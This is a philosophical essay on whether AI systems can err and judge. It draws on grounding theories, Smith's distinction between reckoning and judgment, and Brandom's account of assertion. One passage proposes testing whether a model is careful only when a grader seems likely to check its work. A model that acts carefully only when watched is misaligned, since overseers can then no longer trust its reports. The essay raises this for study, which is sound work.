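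This also counts against Haugeland, who would have to say that a hunting spider perceives no object. He could reply that the spider has only mundane skills, and that nothing in it determines whether it is responding to the fly or to a certain pattern on its eyes. But the patterns on its eyes vary widely while its response stays fixed on the fly, and psychologists explain its success by saying that it perceives where the fly is. Burge seems to have the stronger argument, at least for perception.

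Burge distinguishes perceiving from judging, though. Seeing a brown shape at a certain distance is different from thinking that it is a deer. For Burge, such a thought has the structure of a claim, and one can use it in reasoning, but it doesn't require the concept of belief or of error. His spider only perceives, so it isn't an example of judgment. The example still undermines the claim that only a creature that understands mistakes can make them, which Davidson needed to exclude the dog.

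Burge's book predates LLMs and doesn't support a simple verdict on them. A text-only model perceives nothing, so his evidence about vision doesn't apply to it. A network that recognizes a bracelet from any angle and in dim light has something like perceptual constancy, but one would have to show that it picks out the bracelet itself rather than just features of images.

### Errors that come from functions

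If a spider can be wrong without knowing what a mistake is, something other than that knowledge must explain why it is wrong. Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske both explained error in terms of functions. A heart that stops pumping has failed even if no doctor ever sees it. On the usual account, pumping blood is the heart's function because earlier hearts helped animals survive by doing it, which is why there are still hearts. Similarly, some internal states have the function of carrying information about the world. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) gives the example of cells in the visual part of the brain whose function is to detect edges. If they fire when there is no edge, they misrepresent the scene.

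Dretske's best-known example is a bacterium that contains tiny magnets. In northern seas, the Earth's magnetic field guides it down, away from oxygen, which is poisonous to it. A bar magnet can send it up to the surface, where it dies. Its magnets may then have misrepresented where the safe water was, or they may have correctly indicated the direction of a magnetic field that didn't lead to safe water. Dretske thought that which of these is right was unsettled for a creature so simple that it has only one way to get its information, but that learning could help settle it for others. Millikan instead asks what the rest of the organism needs from the magnets' state. The bacterium's way of swimming helps it only if there is safe water ahead, so on her view the state is about safe water, and the bar magnet makes it false.

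Haugeland had considered functions and rejected them. Huemer retells Haugeland's example of a species of bird that lives among butterflies. Most of the yellow butterflies are poisonous, and the birds have evolved to avoid anything yellow. One day a starving bird turns away from a harmless yellow butterfly. It has done exactly what it evolved to do, but it would have been better off eating the butterfly. Haugeland doubts that biology gives us any grounds to say that the bird mistook the butterfly for a poisonous one, rather than that it successfully avoided something yellow.

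Millikan can answer as she does for the bacterium. Avoiding yellow helped the bird's ancestors only when the butterfly was poisonous, so the response is about poison, and in this case it was false. Her account also passes a version of Haugeland's test, because a large enough magnet could mislead all the bacteria at once, though they can't find out that they have been misled.

Burge raises a different objection, that inaccurate representations can still help an animal survive. A rabbit that runs from ten harmless noises for every fox is wrong ten times out of eleven, but it may be doing just what natural selection favoured. If so, being inaccurate is not the same as failing a biological function. Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that frequent false alarms can be worth tolerating when missing a predator would be fatal, but they treat this as a special case. In their view, representations could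 not guide animals well unless they were accurate enough, often enough.

### Can text give a model something to be wrong about?

On a function-based account, a machine might be wrong in its own right if training had given its states the appropriate functions. A thought experiment by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrates an obvious difficulty with LLMs. A brilliant octopus taps an undersea telegraph cable between two castaways, learns the statistical patterns in their messages, then cuts the cable and starts answering each of them in the other's place. It has never encountered a coconut, so its messages about coconuts seem to mean something only to the castaways. Coelho Mollo and Millière call the corresponding problem for LLMs the vector grounding problem, because LLMs represent words as lists of numbers, or vectors.

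They argue that a model can solve the problem if it meets two conditions. First, its internal states must carry information, directly or indirectly, about things in the world. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can still think about it because they learned of it from others. Similarly, LLMs learn from text written by people who had encountered the things they wrote about or learned of them from others.

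Second, training must have selected the states because they carry this information. This is harder to show, since an LLM's immediate task is only to predict the next token. Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on later training. In their simplified example, human judges compare pairs of answers and prefer the more truthful one, and training then makes that kind of answer more probable. States that help the model give true answers survive this process because they carry information about the facts, and so they acquire the function of carrying it. When the model later says something false, it fails by a standard that concerns the world and not just the statistics of text. Even an unreliable model can have states with this function, just as a diseased heart still has the function of pumping.

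Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more cautiously that predicting text might sometimes be enough. Researchers trained a model called Othello-GPT only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, with no information about the board. They found internal states that recorded whether each square was empty, held one of the current player's pieces or held one of the opponent's. When they altered the state for one square, the model's predictions changed to match the altered board. The model had evidently come to track the board because this helped it predict moves. But Othello has strict rules and a fixed set of pieces, and Coelho Mollo and Millière expect the same to happen with ordinary text only in limited areas.

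Their account makes a model's history essential. Suppose that a computer assigned random weights to an untrained network and they happened to match those of a trained model exactly. The two would give the same answers, yet Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that only the trained model's states would be about anything. This is hard to accept, though other theories that rely on history have the same consequence, for people as well as machines. It also means that we could not tell whether a system can be wrong in this sense from its behavior and weights alone, without knowing how it was trained.

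### Whose truth does training select for?

The example of the human judges has attracted several objections. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that developers train LLMs to predict tokens at every stage of training, so any beliefs an LLM had would be about which tokens go together. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) argues instead that the later training tends to select against bad answers *because* of what is wrong with their meaning. This seems the better description when judges reject an answer because it is false. The algorithm still adjusts the probabilities of tokens, but the answer's falsehood is part of why it adjusts them as it does.

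A harder objection to answer is that judges reward what they believe, which may not be true. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* concludes that this later training directs an LLM's representations towards human beliefs. As with the mislabelled bracelets, training would reward the model for repeating any error that all the judges shared. This is Haugeland's worry about communities again, because a standard that consists of what people accept can't show that they are all wrong. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, also considers the problem unsolved, though he agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière about the kind of connection to the world a solution must provide.

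A defender of functions could say that the judges were right most of the time, and that the truth of their beliefs helps explain which states survived. That works for common knowledge, but not for subjects on which the judges were mostly wrong or just guessing. The objection is also much weaker for systems whose training doesn't depend on approval. In a 2026 post on their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to robots trained on images, language and movement together, which keep some internal states because those states help them act successfully. If the robot misjudges where a cup is, it will knock the cup over, whatever anyone believes. Testing code gives similar feedback, at least if the test is a good one.

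One might also object that too many things have functions. Wojciech Kryszak, a reader who commented on the post, pointed out that the internal states of a simple industrial controller were also chosen because they guide successful behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière can largely accept this, because their claims are modest. They say that edge-detecting cells in the brain represent edges without understanding or knowing anything about them. They explicitly don't claim that LLMs understand language or have any conception of truth and falsity.

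They also raise the possibility that what an LLM represents doesn't match human concepts. Its training might have selected a state for tracking some feature that deer share with certain cows and that we have no word for. The model might then call a cow a deer while that state was working perfectly. We would read the sentence as false, but there would be no corresponding failure inside the model.

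### Which kinds of error do current systems have?

Anyone can interpret a chatbot's output as a false claim. If Coelho Mollo and Millière are right, models trained for accuracy can also fail at a function of their own. Some agents correct themselves, as GPT-6 Astra did in the ARC-AGI-3 games. The accounts differ on how close this brings a system to judgment. None of them applies straightforwardly to current systems, since most of these philosophers wrote before LLMs existed.

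| Account | What judgment requires | What it would probably grant current systems |
|---|---|---|
| Haugeland | Commitment to standards, including readiness to give up a practice | Self-correction, but not commitment |
| Davidson | Self-correction with an understanding that one was wrong, learned by talking with others about shared things | Self-correction; the understanding is in doubt |
| Burge | A thought with the structure of a claim, which can be false even if the thinker has no concept of error | Unclear, especially for models that only process text |
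| Millikan and Dretske | At least a state that can fail in its function of carrying information, and that guides behaviour | Failure of function, if training counts as the right kind of selection |
| Coelho Mollo and Millière | They don't say; failure of function is enough for representation | Failure of function, but no verdict on judgment |

Commitment is the hardest of these to test for. Rousse, a philosopher at Berkeley, divides the related idea of answerability into forming commitments, keeping them over time, detecting conflicts and revising commitments. A researcher could look for each of these in an agent. Huemer doubts that outside observation can establish whether something is really committed to a rule, particularly if it is very unlike us. But we rely on people's conduct to decide how committed they are, and it would be strange to ignore the same evidence from a machine.

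The ARC games don't provide that evidence, because the picture of the grid is never false. When the picture contradicts a model's rule for the game, either the rule is wrong or the model has misread the picture. On a hospital ward, the rule could be wrong, but so could the observation. Suppose an agent's cameras show the same patient number in two beds at once. The agent should keep to the standard that nobody is in two places at once, and suspect a misread bracelet. If this keeps happening and the bracelets are legible, it should begin to doubt that the hospital gives each patient a different number. An agent would lack resilience if it concluded that one patient had two bodies, or if it kept blaming the cameras for years.

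An agent that handled such conflicts well, including ones its developers had not foreseen, would do what the deer argument requires. Haugeland would still deny that it was committed unless it also cared about getting things right, since he thought the trouble with AI was that computers "don't give a damn". But the walker's two sightings conflict because the walker holds firmly that deer don't turn into cows. The argument doesn't show that the walker also has to care, so Haugeland needs a separate argument for that.

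## Why did Brian Cantwell Smith say that computers reckon but do not judge?

Haugeland's argument about the deer and the cow left open whether a thinker also has to care about being right. Brian Cantwell Smith made caring central in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a book he dedicated to Haugeland. He argued that nothing can take an object to be an object unless it cares about getting that object right, and that computers don't care about anything.

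Smith was a computer scientist as well as a philosopher. In the 1980s he developed 3Lisp, a programming language whose programs could examine and change how they were running, and he spent fifteen years at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center. He expected AI to matter as much as the Scientific Revolution. But he feared that people would rely on reckoning where they needed judgment, and that reckoning would impress them so much that they would expect human thinking to be more like it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell quotes both fears in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI* (2026).

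"Reckoning" is Smith's word for handling representations without understanding what they are about. A hospital program reckons when it compares a drug code with an allergy code and blocks the order. The staff can read the codes as referring to penicillin and a patient, but in Smith's view the program understands neither. In *Reckoning and Judgment*, a summary of a 2019 talk, Smith describes judgment as "dispassionate, deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action" that suits the situation.

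The book is one continuous argument, but its main steps are roughly these:

1. To judge that something is so, a system must register the world, which means finding it intelligible as objects, properties and relations.
2. To register an object as an object, a system must distinguish the object from its own representations of it, and defer to the object when they disagree.
3. A system can do this only if the difference between right and wrong matters to it.
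4. Nothing matters to any existing computer, and no current approach to AI would change that.
5. Therefore, existing computers do not judge.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them.

### Objects as an achievement

On a map of Georgian Bay in Ontario, every island has a sharp outline and is easy to count. An aerial photograph also shows the rock beneath the water, which makes it hard to say where each island ends or how many there are. Smith thinks the world is more like the photograph, as the London Review of Books' *Insanely complicated, hopelessly inadequate* explains. Intelligence has to divide the world into objects rather than start with them ready-made, and how people do this depends partly on their interests and culture. A sailor might count every rock that could sink a boat, while a builder counts only those that could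 hold a house. But Smith still thinks the rocks are real, and that a good way of dividing up the world has to fit the detail that is there.

Smith thinks this explains why rule-based AI failed. Programmers gave these systems a ready-made description of the world, made up of symbols such as "kidney" and "infection" and rules that connected them. Hauser, in a review also titled *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, imagines such a system suggesting boiling water as a treatment for an infected kidney. Boiling does kill the infection, and the program has no other information about kidneys that would count against the idea. Hauser says these systems were "merely registering human registrations". Smith objects to the categories in which programmers wrote the rules, whereas Dreyfus had objected to the rules themselves. The London Review of Books gives a real example from medical computing, where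 one standard vocabulary counts arteries as soft tissue. It therefore has to count a dangerous bulge in the aorta as a disorder of soft tissue, which is logically correct but seems out of place.

Machine learning starts closer to the photograph. A neural network takes in huge numbers of pixel values and finds weak correlations among them, so nobody has to tell it in advance what the objects are. Smith gave it credit for this. In *What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence*, his short version of the argument for Scientific American, he points out that a network looking at an X-ray could classify a tumour as lung cancer and also retain its density and shape, which might affect the choice of drug. The problem arises when people use such a network only to produce a label or a credit score. Hauser describes this as a "conceptual collapse" that repeats the mistake of rule-based AI at the last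 step. Smith doubted that "explainable AI" would help much for the same reason, as an explanation in human terms forces the network's detail back into human categories.

In the Scientific American article, Smith conceded that some game-playing systems were learning to register the world in relevant ways on their own, while other systems copied labels that people had supplied. This concession has since become more important. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, had to work out for itself what the objects were in the ARC-AGI-3 games. So the first premise alone doesn't exclude computers.

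Smith thinks computers lack the ability to question the way they register things. If he seemed to see a cup of coffee jump two inches into the air by itself, he wouldn't believe it. He would suspect that he had blinked, that someone had bumped the desk or that there was an earthquake. If nothing like this explained it, he might have to replace the concepts he was using. This is close to Haugeland's account of objects, but Smith adds that no finite model of the world is enough for judgment, because a model already divides the world up in some way, and judgment has to be able to assess that division. He draws a comparison with a child who lets a catastrophe happen and then protests, "But I did everything you said!", when the adults could not have said everything that mattered.

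People don't have a complete model of the world either, but they manage by revising the incomplete ones they have. So lacking a complete model can't be what separates people from computers, and we would have to find out whether a learning system can revise its concepts when they fail.

### The stick in the drive

Smith uses a USB stick to illustrate the difference between an object and a representation of it. You plug in your stick and tell the computer to copy a file to the stick in slot A. Just before the copying starts, a trickster swaps your stick for another. The computer copies the file onto the trickster's stick.

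What bothers Smith is that the computer "does not have the capacity to distinguish the two cases", as Keer (2022) quotes him in *Let’s try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again*. The trick might have worked on a person too, but the computer can't separate the description "what is in the drive" from the particular stick that fits it at a given moment. Your stick fitted that description a second ago and the trickster's does now, but the stick you meant is still your own, even when it is in the trickster's pocket.

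At the moment of copying, the two sticks may affect the computer in exactly the same way, so better sensors wouldn't necessarily help. Smith was therefore not satisfied with a movement in AI and cognitive science that emphasized bodies and close interaction with the environment. The computer already interacts closely with whatever is in the slot, but it has no relation to the stick that is gone. Smith thinks representation exists to let us behave appropriately towards things that aren't affecting us at the moment.

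The same thing could happen on a hospital ward. Two patients swap beds during the night, and in the morning a nurse gives the patient in bed four a drug meant for Mr Jones. When the nurse hears about the swap, they understand at once that Mr Jones is now by the window and hasn't had his drug, and that "the patient in bed four" was only a way of finding him.

The nurse's reaction shows what Smith means by deference, which is giving the world precedence over a representation when the two conflict. A program that always replaces old data with new data doesn't defer in this sense, because the new data may be wrong. Nobody can compare a representation directly with the world, so deference can't require that either. The nurse relies on sight, memory and what colleagues say, but treats all of these as evidence about a patient who may differ from what any of them suggest.

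Hauser complicates Smith's account by pointing out that AI systems increasingly create part of the social world, so deferring to the world can mean deferring to their output. A credit score is supposed to represent how likely someone is to repay a loan, but it also helps determine whether they get one. Smith's distinction can survive this if we separate the score itself from what it is supposed to represent. A bank clerk should accept that a customer's score is 580, but that score may wrongly predict whether the customer would repay.

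### Would today's agents do any better?

Many USB sticks have a serial number, so with a few lines of code a program could record the number when you click and refuse to copy if it changes. But the trickster could forge the number. The program still relies on a description, now "the stick in slot A with this number" instead of "the stick in slot A", and a different stick can fit that too. Further checks would make the description longer without changing this.

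However, people also recognize things by their features, and a good enough copy of your stick would deceive you too. If relying on features prevented a system from thinking about a particular thing, it would prevent people from doing so too. The example must therefore depend on whether the system can understand that the stick could have been swapped for a copy.

An AI agent that keeps records might be able to recognize that they could be wrong. Suppose it logged that it saved the payroll file to Anna's USB stick, but the stick is empty when she plugs it in again. A bad agent would insist that the log shows a successful copy. A better one would consider that the file may have been copied to a different stick, check whether a stick was disconnected just before the copy, and warn Anna that a stranger may have the payroll file. It would be distinguishing the stick that was plugged in from the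 one it was supposed to use.

An LLM that can explain all this when someone describes the case may only have learned how people talk about swaps. It would be more impressive if an agent worked it out in the middle of another task, when trusting the log would be easier. Nobody seems to have published a test of agents on this case, but one wouldn't be hard to build. Some trials should have an accurate log and a faulty new reading, so that an agent couldn't pass just by believing the latest reading.

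An agent that passed would have the capacity that Smith said the computer lacked. His example shows that a simple copy command lacks it, but gives no reason to think that every computer must. Giannakidou and Mari (2024) take up Smith's distinction in *The Human and the Mechanical* and argue that ChatGPT can't form judgments because it doesn't relate to reality. They note that a person who is told it is raining can check by looking out of the window. Their argument has a similar problem, because an agent with a camera can also check this way.

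Smith could reply that the agent's distinctions still matter only to Anna. If the payroll ends up with a stranger, only she has a problem. But then the USB example alone doesn't show that the agent only reckons, and the argument depends on the claim that these distinctions don't matter to the agent.

### "Computers don't give a damn"

Smith's strongest premise is that a system can register an object as an object only if there is right and wrong for it and, as he writes in a passage that Mitchell quotes, "that difference must matter, *to it*". A smoke alarm can be right or wrong, but the difference matters only to the people in the house.

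Smith took the idea from Haugeland, whose remark that computers "don't give a damn" comes from a 1979 essay on language. In *Haugeland's understanding*, Lemelin (2025) asks whether this essay applies to LLMs. One of Haugeland's examples was the sentence "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet." Readers know that the raincoat was wet, not the bathtub, because they know why people leave raincoats in bathtubs. Programs of the time had great difficulty with such sentences. Lemelin reports that ChatGPT explains this one easily, and that researchers who ran the best-known test of this kind, the Winograd Schema Challenge, now accept that LLMs have beaten it. He grants that LLMs appear to meet all the essay's conditions on common sense and following a story.

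But Haugeland also set a condition on the reader. He thought that only someone who cares about who they are, as a person whose life continues, can care about guilt, folly or self-respect. Ordinary conversations are full of such things, so in his view only a being that cares can really read.

Lemelin draws on the German philosopher Martin Heidegger to argue that care can't simply be added to a machine that already has language skills and common sense. In *Being and Time* (1927), Heidegger used "care" for the way people's own lives are always an issue for them. We start from circumstances we didn't choose, we are busy with what is in front of us, and we understand both in light of what we might become. Lemelin argues that these relations to past, present and future depend on one another, and that nobody could build them separately and then assemble them.

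Lemelin calls a theory "additive" if it holds that people and machines share an ability to process language and that people add care to it. His own view is "transformative", a term he adapts from the philosopher Matthew Boyle, who argued that reason changes the nature of human perception rather than being added to the kind of perception animals have. Defenders of AI often point out that aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. Lemelin answers that LLMs and people are not doing the same thing in different ways, because care changes what understanding is.

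His example is a biologist who studies cell division. To get her results right, she has to attend both to what she sees and to her field's standards for what is possible. Getting them right matters to her because of her goals, her self-esteem and her sense of who she is. If the field's whole framework stops working, the responsible thing may be to abandon it, even if she loses her professional identity.

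This is a convincing description of what science means to a scientist, but it is less clear that it shows what understanding requires. Lemelin himself says that recent advances show no sign of a principled limit on what LLMs can output. If a system without care could respond exactly as the biologist does in every situation, we would need some other reason to believe that care had transformed her understanding. If it would respond differently, perhaps by never giving up a failing framework, experiments could reveal the difference, and we can't assume the result in advance.

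Lemelin could say that two things may differ even if nobody can tell them apart, like a perfect forgery and a real banknote. But the banknote is real because the central bank issued it. To make the same reply about care, he would have to say what fact about the biologist makes her attention to her results a case of caring.

### Judges with nothing to gain

The demand for care also seems to conflict with the word "dispassionate" in Smith's definition. Courts remove a judge who owns shares in a company being sued, and surgeons generally avoid operating on their own children. We often trust people's judgment more when they have nothing to gain or lose, which should count in a computer's favour.

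Smith's answer is that judgment involves a "dispassionate passion", which Mitchell explains as being fair and open-minded while also being committed to the world and caring about it. A good judge doesn't mind which side wins but cares very much whether the verdict is right. Someone equally happy to convict the innocent and the guilty would be impartial in a way, but would be a bad judge because they wouldn't care about getting the verdict right.

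This reply works if the requirement is to care about the truth, but not for every version of the requirement. Smith also writes that there must be "real-world threats to which the system is vulnerable", and Schrier, in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith*, says that AI has no "skin in the game". A judge whose family will die if the defendant goes free has a great deal at stake, and will probably judge worse because of it.

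Schrier's example has the same difficulty. He contrasts a program that labels a picture "cat" with someone who refuses to do so because the cat would then become dinner, and who knows that refusing might upset the host. This person has a stake and a conscience. But the animal is a cat whether or not anyone eats it, and someone who refuses to say so confuses a theoretical judgment with a practical one. The better answer is that it is a cat and nobody should cook it. Caring about the cat helps someone decide whether to cook it, but classifying it correctly requires caring about what it really is.

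### Arguing from what machines lack

Some philosophers object to listing what machines lack. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, defend the view that LLMs are complete linguistic and cognitive agents. They start with everyday observations, such as that ChatGPT understands our question when we ask for the capital of France. They then use assumptions about how mental abilities depend on one another to argue that it has other mental abilities.

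Cappelen and Dever call their opponents' strategy the "game of lacks". A sceptic names something that thought supposedly requires, such as a body or a concept of truth, and says that ChatGPT doesn't have it. One of the eight versions they answer is that nothing is better or worse for ChatGPT, which is close to what Smith says. To succeed, the sceptic has to show both that the requirement is real and that ChatGPT fails to meet it. Their opponents can also turn the argument around:

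- **Smith's direction:** understanding requires caring, and ChatGPT doesn't care, so it doesn't understand.
- **The reverse:** understanding requires caring, and ChatGPT does understand, so it cares.

Both arguments are valid and share a premise, so choosing between them depends on whether we are more certain that ChatGPT understands or that it doesn't care. Smith wouldn't accept that we simply observe ChatGPT understanding, because he already allows that people can interpret reckoning as if it involved understanding. But we don't simply observe that nothing matters to a computer, either. It takes more argument to establish this about an agent that pursues a goal for hours and finds ways round obstacles than about a copy command, because the agent at least acts as if something matters to it.

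Cappelen and Dever also criticize two shortcuts that some sceptics take. The first is to move from "ChatGPT predicts text" to "ChatGPT just predicts text", which is much like the redescription fallacy. Smith doesn't do this, because he names a condition for judgment and argues that computers don't meet it. The second is to treat bad performance as proof that there is no mind, which would imply that small children don't have minds either.

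### When does checking become caring?

Perhaps caring about the truth is just a way of dealing with mistakes. Smith's story about the coffee cup suggests this because it mentions no feelings. He notices that something impossible seems to have happened, refuses to accept it, and looks for the error to repair it. He also says that a system with judgment must be willing to "go to bat for the truth", which sounds like something we could observe. On this view, a system cares about the truth to the extent that it looks for its own errors without prompting, gives something up to correct them, and sticks to a well-supported answer when a user demands a different one. Caring would then come in degrees, and a blood-pressure monitor that retakes an odd reading would care only very slightly.

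One could object that behaviour trained to look like care is not care. If developers reward a model for double-checking its work, it will double-check, just as a salesperson can learn to ask after customers' children without being interested in them. Lemelin's transformative view supports this objection, because it implies that two systems can produce the same outputs without having the same capacity.

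We can tell that the salesperson's interest in the children is feigned because the questions stop once there is no chance of a sale. Researchers can test a model in a similar way, by comparing what it does when a grader is likely to check its work with what it does when nobody seems to be watching. If it is careful only when its work is likely to be checked, it has learned to get good grades, and the rejoinder is correct.

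But if the model remains careful when nobody is watching, when being careful makes its task harder, and in situations very different from its training, the fact that training produced the behaviour is no longer enough to show that the model doesn't care. Nursing schools also use marks and reprimands to train students to check allergy bracelets, and many students come to care whether the patient is safe. Their training explains how they came to care, but it doesn't make the care fake. Anyone who still says that the model doesn't care must point to some other difference between it and the nurse. The obvious candidates are that the nurse is conscious, is alive and has a body.

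### Does the argument need consciousness, life or a body?

Smith didn't insist on any of these. Schrier reports that he was sympathetic to materialist theories of the mind and said several times that his arguments didn't exclude genuinely intelligent AI. Giannakidou and Mari go much further. They say that AI can't form judgments of any kind because it is inanimate and so, by definition, lacks what Aristotle called *logos*, the capacity for language and reason. But anyone who thinks that a machine could have language and reason will reject this definition, so it can't settle the dispute.

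Life and bodies are relevant because living things have something to lose. On Schrier's reading, every living creature has some commitment to the world, since an organism whose reactions don't fit what is happening will soon be in trouble. He suggests that AI's problem may be that it has no body to suffer the consequences. But something can have a stake in what happens without caring about it. A drought is bad for an oak tree, though the oak presumably doesn't care. Similarly, if engineers gave an agent something to lose by deleting it after too many errors, we would still have to ask whether it minded.

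A vulnerable body may not be necessary either. Lemelin stresses that Haugeland and Heidegger were interested in death as the collapse of a whole way of making sense of the world and oneself, as when a scientist's specialty turns out to be unworkable, and not in biological death. An artificial system could face such a collapse in principle, but only if it had a lasting view of the world and of its own place in it. Smith also required something like a self. In another passage Mitchell quotes, he says one can't take an object to be an object without taking oneself to be a knower. This resembles Kant's "I think", and it is just as hard to say what the self would be in an LLM.

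Smith's argument may depend on consciousness, although his Scientific American article never mentions it. Many people find it obvious that nothing can matter to a being that feels nothing. If they are right, we can't be more certain that computers don't care than that they don't feel. If they are wrong, caring must consist of something other than feeling, and a machine without feelings might be capable of it.

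So the argument requires that something matter to the system, but Smith doesn't explain enough about what that involves. David Chapman, a writer who hadn't read the book, made a good guess in a comment on Keer's review. He suggested that Smith's key observation was that nobody clearly understands what "actually caring about the world" could mean, and that AI systems completely lack it. But if nobody clearly understands what such caring is, that is a reason to be less confident that AI systems lack it.

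### Mitchell on language models

Smith died in 2025. At a symposium in his honour the following year, Mitchell said that his assessment of AI was still true, including his statement that no approach to AI had even begun to deal with how to build or develop judgment.

She argues, in part, that LLMs never had to achieve registration for themselves, because people had already divided the world into objects and written about them. LLMs received it "on a silver platter" as text. This fairly describes how LLMs get most of their categories, but children also get many of theirs from the people who talk to them. The description fits less well when a system learns from images or from the results of its own actions.

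Mitchell also says that AI lacks the kind of world model that lets people handle new situations. She illustrates this with a Sesame Street book in which the monster Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. After seeing all the rooms, he opens a door labelled "Everything Else" and finds himself outside. She says that however much data developers use to train an AI system, there will always be situations the data doesn't cover, and that AI can't yet deal with these reliably.

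The evidence doesn't support Mitchell's general claim that AI systems lack world models. Othello-GPT's record of the board counts against it, and so does GPT-6.2 Astra's success in the ARC-AGI-3 games. But designers decided what each game contained, so Mitchell may be right about reliability outside such designed settings. Smith's argument doesn't depend on her claim about world models, because he wrote that to have judgment, a system must also be able to question its model.

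Her remaining reason is closer to his. She says chatbots can talk about their beliefs and desires but don't have any, because they have no self for which anything is at stake. She adds, "At least that's my view." The caution is appropriate. A chatbot would have learned to talk this way from human writing whether or not it had a self, so its talk is poor evidence that it has one, but that doesn't show that it has none.

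### Recognizing objects and being wise

Keer admired the book but felt "an unsteadiness" about what "judgment" means in it. In one passage she quotes, judgment is the understanding needed to take objects to be objects and to know the difference between appearance and reality. In another, it is what we say people lack when they ignore consequences or fail to uphold justice, and Smith compares it to phronesis, Aristotle's practical wisdom. Keer found the discussion of the USB stick fairly specific but couldn't tell how it connected with the rest. Krishnan (2020) noticed a related gap in Smith's use of Heidegger. Smith adds ethical content to Heidegger's ideas that doesn't obviously come from Heidegger's texts.

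Smith could say that he is describing an ideal, since he called judgment the standard to which human thinking should aspire. An ideal judge would be both realistic and wise. But most people fall short of that ideal too, so it can't mark a sharp line between people and computers. Any sharp line would have to come from the more basic ability to take objects to be objects.

That ability doesn't make someone wise. A nurse who steals morphine knows that a corridor can look empty without being empty, and cares intensely about the difference. If the stock list shows twelve ampoules but the cupboard contains eleven, the nurse accepts that there are eleven. This nurse registers objects, defers to them and has a great deal at stake, but is not practically wise. A computer that met all of Smith's conditions for registering objects could also lack practical wisdom. Callous advice from an AI system therefore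 doesn't show that the system can't register objects, for example by telling a USB stick from the slot it is in.

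## Must a judge answer to others for what it says?

The American philosopher Robert Brandom looks for judgment in what speakers owe one another, rather than in a system's relation to objects, as Smith did. A nurse who says that a patient is allergic to penicillin gives colleagues something to rely on, and has to defend the claim or take it back if someone disputes it. If making a claim requires all this, an LLM that writes "the patient is allergic" may not have made one, even if the sentence is true.

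Whether this matters for judgment depends on which comes first, judging or asserting. Frege thought that an assertion makes public a judgment the speaker has already made. *Asserting* (Brandom 2019, first published in 1983) draws on the philosopher Michael Dummett, who reversed the order and called judgment "the interiorization of the external act of assertion". On Dummett's view, people learn to make claims to each other before they can make them silently, and only something that can assert can judge. Frege's view leaves open that a machine that can't assert might still judge. Even on Dummett's view, a person can judge without an audience. A nurse alone on a night shift can judge that a patient is allergic, and could explain why if asked in the morning.

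### Licence and responsibility

Brandom thinks that asserting a claim licenses other people to repeat it and draw conclusions from it, and makes the speaker responsible for justifying it if anyone challenges it. He compares the licence to a theatre ticket, which entitles its holder to a seat that it would be wrong to take without a ticket. He treats an assertion as in order until someone challenges it, because if every assertion needed a licence from an earlier one, nobody could make the first. Once challenged, the speaker must give reasons, which are further assertions that others can challenge, and no rule settles in advance where this has to stop. Sometimes the challenger needs a reason too. If a nurse reports a red bracelet in plain view, a colleague who doubts it should be able to say why, perhaps because the light is bad.

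In his 1994 book *Making It Explicit*, Brandom describes conversation as a kind of scorekeeping. Each participant keeps track of what everyone has committed themselves to and what they are entitled to say. Suppose a pharmacist keeps score while a nurse and a doctor discuss a patient:

| What happens | The nurse's score | The doctor's score |
|---|---|---|
| The nurse tells the doctor that the patient is allergic to penicillin | Committed to the allergy, and entitled by default | Not committed, but free to rely on the nurse |
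| The doctor tells the pharmacist that the patient is allergic and so can't have amoxicillin | No change | Committed to both claims, and entitled through the nurse |
| The pharmacist objects that the chart lists no allergies, and the doctor refers this to the nurse | Still committed, and now owes a reason | Still committed, but dependent on the nurse's answer |
| The nurse says that the patient is wearing an allergy bracelet | Also committed to the bracelet, and entitled again | Entitled again |
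| The pharmacist shows that the bracelet has another patient's name on it, and the nurse has no other reason | Still committed to the allergy, but no longer entitled | Still committed to both claims, but no longer entitled |
| The nurse and the doctor withdraw what they said about the allergy | Committed only to having seen a bracelet | Not committed to either claim |

A stubborn nurse could stay in the fifth row by insisting, without any support, that the patient is allergic. Even after that claim is withdrawn, nobody has claimed that the patient is *not* allergic, so someone still needs to find out.

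Different people may keep different scores. The pharmacist knows that amoxicillin is a kind of penicillin, and so counts the nurse as committed to the claim that the patient is allergic to amoxicillin, even if the nurse has never thought about it. A visitor who didn't know this would leave that commitment off the score.

Brandom's 1983 essay bases the standards for good reasons on what a community will accept, so it faces Haugeland's objection that a whole community can be wrong. Brandom later answered that each scorekeeper distinguishes what others take to be true from what is true. This explains how one pharmacist can coherently think that everyone else on the ward is mistaken. It does less to explain what makes the pharmacist right, which in this case is how the patient's immune system responds.

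### A parrot, a thermometer and a speaker

A parrot can be trained to say "red" when it sees something red, and a talking thermometer can be built to say "red" when a patient's temperature enters the red part of its scale. A nurse looks at a bracelet and says "red" too. All three may be equally reliable, so reliability can't be what makes the nurse's word a claim. Brandom makes this comparison with a parrot and a thermostat in *Semantic Inferentialism and Logical Expressivism*. He adds that even a lump of iron sorts its surroundings into two kinds, by rusting in some and not in others.

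He takes his answer from the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars. The nurse knows what "red" implies and what implies it. A scarlet bracelet is red, a red bracelet is coloured, and a bracelet that is red all over can't also be green. The parrot doesn't treat "that's red" as ruling out "that's green", and would say both if its owner had trained it to. A person has to draw any conclusions from the thermometer's word. So nobody can have just one concept, because part of having a concept is knowing how it bears on others.

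An LLM does much better than the parrot on this test. It can tell you that a scarlet bracelet is red, and that one described as green all over is not. The philosopher Ryan Simonelli has used a theory like Brandom's to argue that training on text could in principle give an LLM a full grasp of concepts, including concepts of colours it has never seen. He calls this sapience without sentience, meaning the system could understand what it says without feeling anything.

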